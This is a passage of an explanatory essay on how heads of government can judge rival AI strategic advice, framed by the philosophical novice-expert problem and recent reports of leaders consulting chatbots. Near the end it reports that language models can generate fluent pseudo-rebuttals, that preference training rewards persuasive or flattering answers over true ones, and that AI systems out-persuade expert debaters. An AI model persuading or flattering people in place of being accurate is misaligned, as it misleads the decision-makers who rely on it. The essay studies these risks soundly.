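# How Leaders Can Judge AI Strategic Advice: The Novice-Expert Problem

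## Leaders, AI advisers and the problem of choosing whom to believe

The novice-expert problem is how to decide which expert to believe without the knowledge to check their claims. Patients face it with doctors, and jurors with forensic witnesses. Heads of government face it most weeks, because no one person knows enough about economics, law, medicine and military planning to judge the advice they receive on all of them. Some of that advice now comes from AI systems. Here, a novice is someone who cannot judge claims in a field from their own knowledge, however capable they are elsewhere. A putative expert is a person or system that claims expertise, whether or not it has any. An AI adviser is an AI system that someone asks what to do or what to expect, while a human makes the decision.

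A hypothetical head of government has three weeks to decide whether her country will sign an international agreement that limits large AI training runs, the long computations that developers use to build their most capable models. She asks two AI advisers from different companies. One recommends signing now, arguing that the first signatories will write the inspection rules and countries that join later will have to accept them. The other recommends waiting a year. It says inspectors cannot yet detect a training run split across several sites, so the agreement would constrain only honest states. Each recommendation comes with forty pages on chip counts, inspection methods and how rival states are likely to behave. The leader is a former tax lawyer. Both documents look competent to her, but she cannot check either argument.

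### What leaders already ask AI systems

Leaders who have talked about their own use of AI describe something more modest. In August 2025, Swedish Prime Minister Ulf Kristersson told the business daily Dagens industri that he often turned to ChatGPT and the French service Le Chat for a second opinion. PC Gamer's *We didn't vote for ChatGPT* (2025) gives examples of the questions he had in mind: "What have others done? And should we think the complete opposite?" Virginia Dignum, a professor of responsible AI at Umeå University, objected that "we must demand that reliability can be guaranteed". Her remark does not address who could give such a guarantee, or how a prime minister would tell a good one from a bad one.

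In October 2026 President Lee Jae Myung of South Korea posted a text on X under the heading "I asked Gemini". His critics had said that the heads of two investigative agencies should stay away from Cabinet meetings, and he had obtained an answer from Google's AI system that this view contradicted the Government Organization Act. Opposition politicians then asked Gemini too. *Why Gemini is at the center of Korean politics* (The Korea Times, 2026) reports that one of them received a warning that attendance could make the agencies look less independent, and that another told a parliamentary audit that regular attendance was inappropriate according to Gemini. These answers need not conflict, because the politicians had asked different questions, and an agency that is legally under the president can still look less independent when its head attends Cabinet meetings. But citizens who heard Gemini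 cited on both sides had learned very little about who was right.

Lee's office said that he was checking legal facts and had not asked an AI how to govern. In a post quoted in Segye Ilbo's *李 “몰라서 제미나이 인용한 것 아냐”… 중수청 배석 반대론엔 “수준 낮은 주장*, Lee wrote that he had not cited Gemini out of ignorance and wanted people to see how elementary his critics' mistakes were. On that account, the public was the novice, not the president, and he was offering it Gemini as a putative expert.

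The episode closest to strategic advice also has the thinnest evidence. TIME magazine reported on 1 October 2026 that President Donald Trump had spent hours questioning Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company, at a White House meeting with Musk in December 2025. One question was how Venezuelans would react if American forces captured Nicolás Maduro. An official who was present told the magazine that Grok answered that many would probably celebrate. American forces captured Maduro weeks later, and IBTimes UK's *Democrats Demand Trump's Grok Chats* (2026) reports that large crowds celebrated. The Korea Times' *Does White House ask AI to decide policy?* (2026) notes that no evidence has emerged that the chatbot determined the operation. Trump has confirmed only that he uses AI. When reporters asked how, he answered, "Well, I don't want to tell you that," according to The Korea Times' *Lee showed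 how he uses AI. Trump isn't telling* (2026).

Other politicians avoid chatbots in their official work. Tech.eu's *AI minister shuns ChatGPT for ministerial business* (2026) reports that Britain's technology secretary, Liz Kendall, and its AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, had not used them for ministerial business since their appointments in September 2025, whereas Kendall's predecessor, Peter Kyle, had asked ChatGPT for policy advice. The invented leader with two rival recommendations on a treaty goes further than any of these people has admitted, but her situation is a fairly short step from asking for a second opinion.

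### Why strategic advice is hard to check

Advice on a treaty differs from advice on a statute, which a lawyer can look up. The economist Eric Van den Steen defines strategy as "the smallest set of choices to optimally guide other ...", and *AI as Strategist* (Gans, 2025) adopts this definition in its formal model of an AI strategist. A decision belongs in that set if it is uncertain beforehand (an obvious choice guides nobody), if others can rely on the leader to carry it out, and if it interacts strongly with many other decisions. Strategy matters most when the choices are hard to undo. Strategic advice, then, is advice on a few uncertain, hard-to-reverse choices that shape many later ones. The agreement on training runs fits this description because, once the country has signed, its ministries will plan data centres, chip imports and research budgets around it.

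The features that make such a choice important also make it hard to judge the quality of the advice. There are few cases to judge it by, since a leader may sign one agreement on training runs in a lifetime, whereas a weather forecaster makes hundreds of forecasts a year. Gans quotes Frank Knight, the economist of risk, who wrote in 1921 of situations "far too unique" for statistics to offer any guidance. Gans's later article for managers, *AI as strategist*, contrasts two questions that a retailer might put to an AI system. If the question is how much stock each shop should hold, managers soon see whether the forecasts work, and they adopt them. If the question is whether the brand will suit the culture of a new region, they have no such run of results to check.

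When there are results, they usually come late. If the adviser who recommends signing now is wrong about who will write the inspection rules, the mistake may take five or ten years to show. By then the leader will probably have left office, and the company will probably have replaced the AI system several times.

Nobody can observe what would have happened if the leader had chosen differently. Suppose she signs and nothing terrible happens. That outcome is consistent with the advice to sign, but it is equally consistent with the claim that waiting a year would have brought better terms.

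Even a clear result can mislead. In Gans's model, which builds on Van den Steen's, a decision adds α to the total if it is correct taken by itself, and γ for each other decision it fits. Suppose, for illustration, that α is 2, γ is 1, and four other decisions are related to the agreement. A government that makes the wrong choice about the agreement but lines up all four related decisions with it scores 4, while a government that chooses correctly but lines up only one scores 3. Anyone who compared the two governments by results would reward the adviser who was wrong about the agreement.

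Gans also allows that rational people with the same information may disagree about the best choice because they start from different beliefs, which economists call differing priors. So when her two advisers disagree, the leader cannot infer that one of them has been careless or dishonest.

Gans is mainly interested in whether the people who must carry out a strategy will believe in it and go along with it. An AI adviser could win over a whole cabinet and still be wrong. Gans also writes that AI does better where data are plentiful and has trouble gaining credibility where decisions depend on judgement. This is his model's starting presumption, which he calls a caricature, and not evidence about present systems.

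### Blind trust, and Goldman's reply

A leader who cannot check the advice she receives may only be able to pick an adviser and hope. The philosopher John Hardwig came close to this view in papers published in 1985 and 1991. He argued that laypeople rely on experts blindly, because they usually lack some of the premises from which the expert reasons, cannot tell how well those premises support the conclusion, and have not heard most of the objections or the replies to them. He still thought that people gain knowledge by trusting experts. But if that trust is blind, it is hard to see how it could be rational, and a leader who picked the right adviser would seem to have been merely lucky.

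Alvin Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, replied that Hardwig had confused two kinds of reason. The novice lacks the expert's own reasons for a conclusion, R, but she may have other reasons, R*, for thinking that the expert has good reasons, or that one expert's reasons are better than a rival's. In the invented case, R would include the engineering facts about how inspectors detect a training run. R* might include the discovery that the company behind one of the advisers would lose a lot of money under the agreement, which the leader can understand without knowing any engineering.

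Goldman gives an example of how much R* can matter. You sit in a parked car with your eyes shut while someone nearby calls out the make and colour of each passing vehicle. You have some reason to believe him. Then you open your eyes and see that he is wearing a blindfold and facing away from the road. You have learned nothing about the cars, but you no longer have a reason to believe him.

Goldman needs this kind of evidence because the main alternative doesn't help a leader whose advisers disagree. Two other philosophers, Tyler Burge and Richard Foley, hold that a listener may accept what a speaker asserts without special evidence that the speaker is reliable, unless there are stronger reasons against it. That may be enough when a stranger gives directions, but a leader cannot accept the claims of two advisers who contradict each other. Goldman calls her situation the novice/2-expert problem,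 and asks whether a novice can justifiably regard one putative expert as more credible than the other, and on what basis. Other scientists can judge an expert by comparing his opinions with their own, but the novice has no opinions in the field, or none she trusts enough to use this way.

A juror with two eyewitnesses is in a similar position. The juror did not see the crime but can find out whether each witness was at the scene and how good each one's eyesight is. The leader can ask some similar questions about an AI system, such as whether it had the final draft of the agreement or an outdated one.

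Goldman defines an expert, in the strong sense, as someone with a large stock of true beliefs about a field and the skill to reach true answers to new questions in it. He also allows a weaker sense, which includes someone who knows the evidence and everyone's opinions about it thoroughly but is still largely wrong on the main questions. The gap between the two is wide for an AI adviser. A system that can summarise every published paper on arms-control inspection has shown expertise in the weak sense, but a leader deciding whether to sign an arms-control agreement needs an expert in the strong sense.

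Goldman claims only that it seems possible for a novice to get reasons of the R* kind, not that she always has them or that they are easy to get. He also thinks it is enough if the novice can justifiably give one expert more credence than the other, even if she fully believes neither. This only partly helps the leader, who may conclude that there is a 60 per cent chance the sign-now adviser is right and will still have to decide whether to sign.

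### What a novice can check

A novice can check some of what an expert says. Goldman calls statements esoteric when they belong to the expert's field and the novice cannot establish from personal knowledge whether they are true. Exoteric statements fall outside the field, and the novice may be able to check them, either at once or later. The claim that the agreement lets a state withdraw on six months' notice is exoteric for a former tax lawyer, who can read the clause, but the claim that inspectors would miss a training run split across four sites is esoteric. An esoteric statement can become exoteric over time. The leader cannot tell today whether two rival states will sign before the end of the year, but everyone will know in January.

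Grok's reported answer about Venezuela included a prediction about crowds that could be checked within weeks. But the celebrations did not settle whether capturing Maduro was wise. Strategic advice tends to combine predictions that can be checked against events with a recommendation that mostly can't be.

Goldman also separates two ways in which a statement can be esoteric. The novice may not understand it, usually because of its technical vocabulary, or may understand it but have no way to judge whether it is true. AI systems are good at fixing the first problem. The leader can ask for the forty pages again in plain language, and then again with examples from tax law. This doesn't improve her ability to judge whether inspectors would miss the split run, though she may well feel that it does. Kristen Michal, the Prime Minister of Estonia, who uses AI to prepare overviews of articles, warned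 in February 2026 that the information can be smoothly presented without always being accurate (European Pravda, *Прем’єр Естонії розповів, що використовує ШІ у своїй роботі*, 2026).

Since the esoteric core of the advice stays closed to her, the leader has to work from what surrounds it. Goldman lists five places where a novice might find evidence for trusting one putative expert over another:

- the arguments that each expert gives for their own view and against the rival's;
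- the agreement of other putative experts with one side or the other;
- appraisals by meta-experts, people able to judge who is an expert, including the appraisals that stand behind degrees and other formal credentials;
- the interests and biases that each expert has in the question;
- the track record of each expert's earlier claims.

He does not claim that the list is complete. Agreement, appraisals, interests and track records can each serve, at least in principle, as an indirect credential, meaning a sign of reliability that a novice can read without judging the advice. Arguments fit this description less well because they are part of the advice.

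### The question put about AI

Goldman had human experts in mind. In 2024, Owen Cotton-Barratt's *Essay competition on the Automation of Wisdom and Philosophy* raised the question about AI systems. He ran the competition with AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, and offered $25,000 in prizes. One suggested topic was what might be needed ("proofs, audits, track record?") for decision-makers, voters and institutions to "correctly trust wise advice from AI systems".

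The organisers used "wisdom" to mean something like thinking that is good at avoiding large-scale errors. Their example of the opposite is a plan in which each step follows cleverly from the last, but the whole ends up working against its original purpose. Such a plan is hard for a novice to judge, because each step would pass inspection. The organisers also expected good advice to become more necessary as advanced AI created situations that nobody had faced before, making experience a poorer guide.

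A leader can fail to judge advice correctly by accepting what is bad or dismissing what is good. Distrusting every AI adviser protects her only against the first mistake. The organisers hoped that trusted, high-quality advice would help people make fewer of the mistakes they later regret.

Goldman's list also includes track records and audits, which are appraisals by someone who knows how to examine the system. Proofs are new, since nobody can prove a theorem about a human adviser but people can at least try to prove one about software. However, a proof needs an exact statement of what is to be proved, and "good at avoiding large-scale errors" is far from exact. The question mark after "track record" is also justified, because an old argument holds that only the wise can recognise wise advice, in which case a leader who needs such advice would be unable to find it.

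## Whether it takes wisdom to recognise wise advice

The argument that it takes wisdom to recognise wise advice is about 2,400 years old. In its fullest form, the recognition regress, it has five steps:

1. A leader lacks the wisdom to settle some question, so she looks for an adviser who has it.
2. To find one, she must tell wise advice from unwise advice that looks much like it.
3. Only someone who already has that wisdom can tell them apart.
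4. She could ask someone else to choose the adviser, but she would need the same wisdom to choose that person.
5. So a leader who needs wise advice can find it only by luck.

Without step 4, the argument would simply be circular. Step 4 makes it a regress, because every chooser needs another chooser. If the conclusion is right, a leader choosing between two rival AI recommendations on a treaty would do no better than by tossing a coin.

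### Three versions of the argument

In Plato's *Charmides*, Critias defines temperance as a knowledge of knowledge, which would let a person tell what he and other people know and don't know. Socrates grants for the moment that such a thing might exist, but asks how it would help someone facing a man who claims to be a doctor. It might show that the man has knowledge of some kind. But to learn whether he knows medicine, the questioner would have to judge whether what the man says and does about health and disease is right. That takes medical knowledge, so only a doctor can expose a false doctor. Goldman traces the novice-expert problem to this passage. Socrates also says that if people could recognise knowledge in others, they would hand each task to someone who knew how to do it, and households and states would run without error.

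A city with several doctors can ask one of them to examine another, but Augustine's *On the Profit of Believing*, written around 391, raises a harder case, in which the missing knowledge is wisdom itself. Most people claim to be wise, at least indirectly, and they disagree so much about what wisdom is that at most one party can have it. Augustine thinks a fool can't use signs to pick the right party, because nobody can recognise the signs of something he has never known. A man who owns no gold can still recognise it because he can see other people's, but only a mind that has wisdom can see it, so a fool who could see it would no longer be a fool.

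Augustine advises his reader to pray for release from error and to obey the commands that the authority of the Catholic Church confirms. His solution doesn't rely on the fool's judgement.

In *The Prince*, written in 1513, Niccolò Machiavelli calls it an axiom that a prince who is not wise himself will never take good advice. The one exception he allows is a foolish prince who happens to hand all his affairs to one very prudent man. The state may then do well, but not for long, because such a man would soon take it from the prince. Machiavelli adds that consulting several people doesn't help, because their advice will conflict, each of them will be thinking of his own interests, and the prince won't be able to reconcile them or see through them. A leader with two AI advisers is in roughly this position, since each adviser comes from a company with its own interests.

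A chapter earlier, though, Machiavelli described three kinds of mind: one that understands things by itself, one that appreciates what others have understood, and one that can do neither. His example is Pandolfo Petrucci, ruler of Siena, whose secretary Antonio da Venafro was highly regarded. Petrucci may not have been able to produce Venafro's ideas, but he could tell good work from bad, so Venafro could not hope to deceive him. The two chapters are consistent if a prince who only recognises good advice can count as "wise". On that reading, the regress is a problem only for leaders who can neither produce good advice nor recognise it.

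In Machiavelli's example, people judged Petrucci clever because he employed Venafro, so they must already have been able to tell that Venafro was capable. Machiavelli doesn't explain how they could tell.

### Gold, fools and touchstones

Augustine divides adults who can reason into the wise and the foolish, so his fool has nothing to start from. The leader isn't a fool in this sense. She lacks the knowledge to settle one question, but as a former tax lawyer she can read a treaty clause and has probably heard many evasive answers. This gives her some judgement to work with, though it doesn't refute the first step of the regress, since she still lacks what the question requires. Augustine also denies only that the fool can find a wise man by "most sure knowledge", whereas a leader choosing between two advisers would gain a lot from doing better than chance.

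His remark about signs is weaker than it looks, and his own example shows why. Gold is hard to recognise by sight, and prospectors have often mistaken pyrite for it. But anyone can scrape a sample across unglazed porcelain, where gold leaves a yellow streak and pyrite a dark one. A buyer can use this test without knowing any chemistry or ever having held real gold. Somebody had to be able to identify gold independently to discover that it leaves a yellow streak, but that person doesn't have to be the buyer.

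So the second step of the regress is false as it stands. A leader can sometimes choose well without judging the advice, if someone has established that a certain sign goes with good advice and she has reason to trust that person. Goldman's sources of evidence, apart from the arguments themselves, are meant to be such signs. It is much less clear who has established such links for strategic advice, where there are few past cases.

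### Recognising and producing

The third step, that only the wise can judge, seems to ignore the many tasks in which checking is easier than doing. Most people would need a while to find the two prime factors of 8,051, but anyone with a pencil can confirm in a minute that 83 times 97 is 8,051. The gap is far larger in an example the mathematician John D. Cook (2024) gives in *Asymmetric generation / verification costs*, the product of two 1,000-digit primes. Checking proposed factors takes a split second, while finding them is practically impossible, and much of the internet's security depends on this. Cook applies the point to generative AI, whose unreliability matters less wherever checking an answer is much easier than producing it.

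NP is the class of problems whose solutions are quick to check. Most computer scientists believe, though nobody has proved, that some of these problems cannot be solved quickly. If strategic advice were like factoring, a leader who could never have written a good recommendation could still confirm one, and the regress would not be a threat.

The AI alignment researcher John Wentworth thinks most important problems, unlike factoring, have solutions that are hard to check. He set out this worry in *What Money Cannot Buy* (2020) and returned to it in *When Money Is Abundant, Knowledge Is The Real Wealth*. Some people probably know which orders a president should give to raise economic output efficiently, but the president can't distinguish them from the millions who claim to know, many of them sincerely. Jeff Bezos could spend a billion dollars on a cure for cancer, but he would have the same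 difficulty choosing whom to pay.

In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* (2024), Wentworth extends this to ordinary purchases. He expects that if he thoroughly researched any object in his house, such as his keyboard or refrigerator, he would usually find defects that make his life worse and that he would have paid to avoid. He didn't notice them when he bought it because he didn't know what to look for, so the manufacturer had little reason to fix them. He likewise expects that if people hand AI safety research to AI systems, the work will be bad in ways they don't notice. He contrasts his view with that of Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher, who on Wentworth's reading thinks that delegation generally works because checking solutions is generally easy.

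Wentworth gives an example close to the leader's situation. A hundred workers each build one part of an expensive product that the company can launch only once, and the product fails if any part fails. After a failed launch, a worker who did his best on a backup connector doesn't know whether he did his job properly, and finding out which parts failed would be a large project in itself. Similarly, a leader may not be able to tell, even in hindsight, whether an adviser did well if the result also depended on many other things.

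Wentworth has also pointed out that checking can be harder than producing, even in mathematics. Anyone can write a computer program that plainly stops, such as one that prints a word and ends. But Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general procedure can correctly determine for every program whether it will stop. A commenter on Wentworth's essay explained that people who produce something can stay within the part of the subject they understand, while people who check have to deal with whatever someone sends them.

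One reply is that the checker can reject a program if it isn't clear whether it stops, and ask for a simpler one or a proof. This can make checking much easier. For example, it is hard to decide whether a huge number is the product of exactly two primes, but easy if the person who supplies the number also supplies the primes. A leader could likewise tell her advisers that she will act only on a recommendation whose reasoning she can follow from start to finish.

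However, strategic choices are uncertain by definition, so a leader who sends back everything she can't check may be left with advice that is sound but useless. Sending advice back also doesn't protect her from bad recommendations that she mistakenly thinks she has understood and checked.

Another reply to Wentworth, from a commenter on his essay, concerns his standard. A buyer has little time to spend on any purchase and only wants it to improve her life, so it doesn't matter much that a month of research would reveal a better refrigerator. This seems right. People gain enormously from products and advice they could not have produced, so delegation can work without thorough checking. But a buyer notices within a day if her refrigerator doesn't cool food, and manufacturers lose money on returns. The market therefore removes the obvious defects, and Wentworth's hidden ones remain. The leader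 has no comparable process to remove even the obvious defects, because no country has signed this treaty before.

Wentworth agrees that his claim could be tested, at great expense, by researching many products in depth. So far, neither he nor his critics have measured how often checking is the easier task, though both can name many examples.

### When the regress does no harm

Suppose that recognising good advice is a little easier than producing it, but much harder than multiplying two numbers. The leader can't recognise the best advice, but she can recognise advice somewhat better than she could have come up with herself. If she learns from it, she can then recognise something better still. She needs some judgement to gain more, but this regress does no harm when each step adds more judgement than it requires.

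In a toy model of this process, someone whose judgement is at level j can recognise, and then learn from, advice up to level 3 + j/2. A leader who starts at 2 reaches 4, then 5, then 5.5. She improves at every step but never gets past 6, because at that level the best advice she can recognise is no better than her own judgement. If the treaty question needs a judgement of 5, two steps are enough, but if it needs 8, no number of steps will do. Someone who could recognise only advice below her own level would make no progress.

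Suppose, as a simplification, that a leader has a 90 per cent chance of choosing well at each of five steps, and that the chances are independent. She gets through all five without a mistake about 59 per cent of the time (0.9⁵). A bad choice early on may also damage the judgement she uses later. Fewer steps are therefore better, and it helps if someone can notice a mistake before she takes the next step.

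Plato comes close to this idea near the end of the passage about doctors. Socrates denies that a knowledge of knowledge would identify the true doctor, but he suggests a more modest benefit. A person who had it would learn other things more easily, and would be better at examining others on subjects he had learned himself. For the leader, this might mean spending two days with an engineer in her own government on a single question, how inspectors detect a training run, and then questioning both AI advisers about it.

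Goldman deliberately leaves such cases aside, assuming that time, cost or ability will keep the novice from becoming an expert before she has to decide. With three weeks to go, a leader probably can't master arms control as a whole, but she may well be able to learn enough about the one or two points on which her advisers disagree.

### Questions of value

So far the leader's problem has been a lack of facts or skill, but some of the disagreement between her advisers may have another source. Even if they agreed about what inspectors can detect and how rivals will behave, they might still disagree about how much guaranteed economic loss a country should accept to reduce a small risk of catastrophe, or about whether a government should be allowed to bind its successors for twenty years.

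Michael Cholbi, in *Moral Expertise and the Credentials Problem* (2007), argued that the regress is especially severe for moral expertise. Only people without moral expertise need an expert's advice, but they can't tell whether advice about a hard case is correct, so they can't recognise the experts' credentials. His argument allows that moral experts may exist.

Sarah McGrath's *Skepticism about Moral Expertise as a Puzzle for Moral Realism* (2011) explains that moral judgements lack the independent check that weather forecasts have. Anyone can check a forecast of rain by looking out of the window the next day, without any skill in forecasting. But to score an adviser's past moral judgements, somebody has to decide which of them were right, and that takes the ability in question. A novice can check an adviser's statement about rival states when January comes, but cannot check in the same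 way whether it is wrong to bind a future government.

The leader can still catch some errors. An adviser may base its moral conclusion on a false claim about the treaty, or may object to binding future governments on arms control while recommending that they be bound on pensions. Checks like these can discredit an adviser, but they can't help the leader choose between two consistent, well-informed advisers who weigh safety and prosperity differently.

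She might ask each adviser to leave the weighing to her, and to say only which priorities would favour signing and which would favour waiting. In many cases this is the best arrangement, and voters elected her partly to make such choices. But it assumes that she knows what she cares about, and Wentworth doubts that people do, even when they are choosing a refrigerator. If an AI system gave him a formal proof that a certain refrigerator was best by his own long-term values, he says, he couldn't check it, because he doesn't understand those values well enough to tell whether the proof's assumptions about them are correct. If he is right, the leader can also be a novice about her own priorities, and she would find it hard to notice when an adviser described them fluently but slightly wrongly.

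### Two tests with real people

Whether weak judges can recognise good answers is partly an empirical question. The psychologists Justin Kruger and David Dunning tested it in the third study of *Unskilled and Unaware of It* (1999). They gave 84 Cornell University students a 20-question test on English grammar. Students in the bottom quarter scored, on average, at the 10th percentile but guessed that their scores were at about the 61st. Several weeks later, Kruger and Dunning invited back 17 students from the bottom quarter and 19 from the top. Each student marked five other students' tests, chosen to reflect the range of scores in the class, then looked at their own test again and re-estimated how well they had done.

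The top students marked more accurately, with an average correlation of 0.66 between their marks and the true scores, against 0.37 for the bottom students. The bottom students also didn't correct their opinion of themselves after seeing better answers, while the top students raised their estimates of themselves after seeing how their classmates had done.

Critics have since challenged the best-known part of this work, the finding that the least skilled overestimate themselves most. If every student guessed the 60th percentile, the bottom quarter would overestimate by nearly 50 points, because their average percentile is about 12, and the top quarter would underestimate. The graph would look much like Kruger and Dunning's, even though the weak students had no less insight into their ability than the strong ones. Joachim Krueger and Ross Mueller argued in 2002 that most of the pattern comes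 from a general tendency to rate oneself above average, combined with the noise in any short test. Gilles Gignac and Marcin Zajenkowski (2020) tested the intelligence of 929 people, used statistical methods that avoid this problem, and found little sign of the effect.

This criticism applies less to the marking task, which compared students' marks with other people's actual scores. The marking result matters most for the regress, and it supports only a mild version. The weak students were worse judges, but their marks still had a correlation of 0.37 with the actual scores, so they tended to give better tests better marks. Grammar is also an unfavourable subject for testing whether recognising a good answer is easier than producing one, because a student who doesn't know a rule will probably fail both to apply it and to notice when someone else breaks it. And a study of 36 students at one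 university is weak evidence about how prime ministers judge advice.

*The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance*, a field experiment in Kenya by Nicholas Otis, Rowan Clarke and colleagues, comes closer to the leader's problem because it involved open-ended advice from an AI system and measured what happened afterwards. The researchers randomly gave some of 640 small business owners an assistant built on OpenAI's GPT-4 that the owners could ask for business advice over WhatsApp. The others received a standard business guide. On average, access to the assistant had no detectable effect on revenues and profits. But owners whose businesses were already doing well gained a little over 15 per cent, according to a revised version of the paper, while those whose businesses were doing badly did about 8 per cent worse.

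Otis and colleagues first reported gains of about 20 per cent and losses of about 10 per cent, and suggested that struggling owners had asked for help with harder problems. In the revised version, they concluded that the two groups asked similar questions and received similar advice, and attributed the difference in results to which suggestions the owners chose and how they carried them out. If that is right, the experiment supports Machiavelli, because similar advice helped owners who could pick out the good parts and hurt those who could not.

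I would put only moderate weight on that reading, because the researchers randomised access to the assistant and not the owners' judgement. Successful owners may also have had more savings or better locations, which would help them carry out any suggestion. GPT-4 dates from 2023, and a better model might offer fewer bad suggestions for a weak owner to pick. The owners did not face strategic choices on the scale of a treaty, and they could usually drop an idea that wasn't working.

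### Levy's objection to the signs

Goldman tries to avoid this problem by having the novice look for signs that the adviser is reliable instead of judging the advice. The philosopher Neil Levy (2024), in *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, argues that this leaves the novice with the same problem, because applying each sign requires knowledge of the field, such as how far its members ought to rely on one another's work. He accepts that Goldman's signs are the right ones and that people use them all the time, but he denies that a novice who is truly unsure whom to believe can use them to find out.

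Levy compares the novice to an epistemic trespasser, the philosopher Nathan Ballantyne's term for an expert who passes judgement on questions in someone else's field. A specialist in the evolution of viruses would be trespassing if she decided, from her own reading of the evidence, that a lockdown would do more good than harm. Trespassers are intelligent and well trained, but they are usually less reliable than the specialists they contradict. A novice who adjudicates between two experts does something similar with less training. Levy concludes that a novice who realises she reached her verdict this way has a reason not to rely on it.

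Levy argues that people who check an expert's credentials are extending trust they already have. They trust a professor because they trust the university that employs her. Someone who distrusts the university can check just as carefully and arrive at a different expert. Levy gives the example of Fox News viewers and New York Times readers. Few in either group have investigated the experts they come across, but both respond sensibly to the experts' short introductions, because they trust the outlet that chose the experts. When one group ends up with worse beliefs, it is usually because of whom it trusted to begin with, not because it checked carelessly. Levy admits that "trust well" may not be useful advice. He would rather work on institutions that make signs of trustworthiness more dependable, as trade associations and stock exchanges did when buyers and sellers stopped knowing each other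 personally.

His argument is strongest for the disputes he mostly has in mind, such as climate change, where a well-funded side has had decades to acquire its own professors, prizes and studies. He says that if track records could settle such a dispute, they would usually have done so already. The leader's dispute is three weeks old, so possibly nobody has yet asked whether each AI adviser was working from the final draft of the treaty. Asking that takes no expertise in arms control.

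Levy concedes in a footnote that choosing between two answers arguably takes less expertise than working one out from scratch, because the judge can build on whatever the rivals agree about. Machiavelli's appreciative mind makes the same kind of choice, and the concession weakens the comparison with trespassing. If both AI advisers accept that inspectors can't yet detect a split training run, the leader doesn't have to judge that claim and can concentrate on how soon detection will become possible. She may well judge that badly too, but reliability is a matter of degree, and Levy's argument doesn't show that she would do no better than chance.

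*Experts: What Are They and How Can Laypeople Identify Them?*, a chapter by the philosopher Thomas Grundmann that Levy cites, is more hopeful. Grundmann agrees that laypeople can't rely on most signs of expertise, and that they can't follow the agreement of experts without first knowing who the experts are. But he thinks they can know that science, when it works properly, admits people with training or talent, exposes them to open competition and rewards rigour. A layperson can therefore treat scientists as experts in a minimal sense and follow the view most of them share. She should stop if she learns that these standards have broken down, as they did when the Soviet state imposed Trofim Lysenko's theories on its biologists.

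Levy could answer that this is one more case of extending trust from an institution to its members. He and Grundmann differ mainly on whether laypeople have good grounds for the trust they start with. Grundmann's grounds seem reasonable for physics or medicine, but they don't carry over to AI advisers, because no comparable institution admits AI systems as strategic advisers and expels the ones that fail. If the leader asks herself why she is inclined to believe the adviser that recommends signing, she may find it is because her office has used the same company's software to draft letters for two years, and it has always drafted them well.

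## Judging an adviser by the arguments it gives

A leader choosing between two AI advisers will probably start with their arguments. Each has given her forty pages and will give her more if she asks. Goldman describes two ways arguments can give a novice reason to believe a conclusion.

In direct argumentative justification, the hearer has good reason to believe the premises and can see that they strongly support the conclusion. The leader can get this justification for part of the case for signing now. As a former tax lawyer, she can read the clause that requires a country joining later to accept the inspection rules as they stand. But she can't check the premise that rival states will obey rules they had no part in writing. Even if she could check every premise, she would still have to judge how strongly they favour signing now over signing next year, and her advisers disagree about that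 as well.

Indirect argumentative justification requires less of the novice, who infers how much each adviser knows from how it argues. Goldman's main sign of greater expertise is dialectical superiority, where one expert offers an apparent rebuttal to all the other's evidence and the other offers none in return. The novice can't tell whether the rebuttals are sound, but she can see which expert fails to reply.

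Suppose the leader sends each adviser's recommendation to the other and passes their replies back and forth. The adviser that favours waiting objects that inspectors can't detect a training run split across several sites. The adviser that favours signing now answers that the agreement also requires records of chip purchases, which would reveal such a run. The first replies that chips bought before the agreement appear in no record. The second doesn't address this and returns to the benefits of joining early. It has also argued that latecomers must accept the existing rules, and the first has answered that the signatories will reopen those rules after two years.

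The leader doesn't know how many old chips there are or whether they matter, but she can see that one adviser has answered every point and the other has left one unanswered. On Goldman's account, she may infer that the wait adviser knows more about inspection, because that best explains the exchange, and that it is therefore more likely to be right. Either inference can fail. The sign-now adviser may have ignored the old chips because any engineer would know they are too slow to matter, and a real expert on inspection can still be wrong about whether to sign.

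### Polish and preparation

Goldman distinguishes dialectical superiority from debating skill. He allows that quick, smooth answers may suggest that an expert has met the objections before, but he calls such signs far more tenuous, because skilled debaters and well-coached witnesses can look better informed than they are. He also cites Scott Brewer, who has written on expert witnesses and warns that demeanour is least trustworthy where people pay highly for it. People paid the sophists for it in ancient Greece, and litigants pay for it in courts where each side hires its own experts.

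Levy thinks the problem is not only one of style. Watching a debate may help a novice spot someone who barely knows the subject. But when both speakers have prepared, he argues, good rebuttals show only familiarity with the issue and skill in argument. He expects a well-prepared debater to outshine an expert every time, unless the expert is also a skilled debater. A lobbyist who has argued about climate change for ten years has heard the usual objections and can answer them, whereas a glaciologist may have spent those years studying glaciers rather than debating.

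This is a strong objection to judging experts by a live debate, where speed counts. It is a little weaker when they write to each other over several days, because a slow expert has time to find the right reply. But AI systems write quickly, smoothly and at any length, so they already have the polish that human experts lack.

They also remove much of the evidence that Goldman's sign depends on. His novice notices that one expert "never manages to offer" a rebuttal. A language model can almost always produce something that looks like a rebuttal, whether or not it has found a flaw in the objection, and the novice can't tell the difference. In the invented exchange, the adviser who recommended signing now left a point unanswered. A leader using a current system would more likely get a three-paragraph reply about old chips.

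Answering every objection is weaker evidence of expertise when non-experts can often do it too. As a made-up example, suppose a leader thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that an adviser is a real expert on inspection, and that a real expert answers every objection 90 per cent of the time. If a non-expert manages this 30 per cent of the time, seeing the adviser do it raises her confidence to 75 per cent (0.9 / (0.9 + 0.3)). If a fluent non-expert manages it 85 per cent of the time, her confidence rises only to about 51 per cent.

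Training may make matters worse, because developers commonly train language models on people's judgements of which answers are better. People often prefer persuasive or flattering answers to true ones, as Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) point out in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*. Training can therefore create what Brewer calls a market for demeanour, in which a convincing manner is rewarded.

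### How well AI systems persuade

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared AI systems with human persuaders in four experiments with 6,923 listeners, reported in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*. In three of the experiments, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with either a person or an AI system, and then rated it again. A control group chatted with an AI system about a non-political topic. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who chose the issues, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The debaters moved listeners 8.3 points further than the control conversation did, and the AI systems moved them 4.6 points further than the debaters did.

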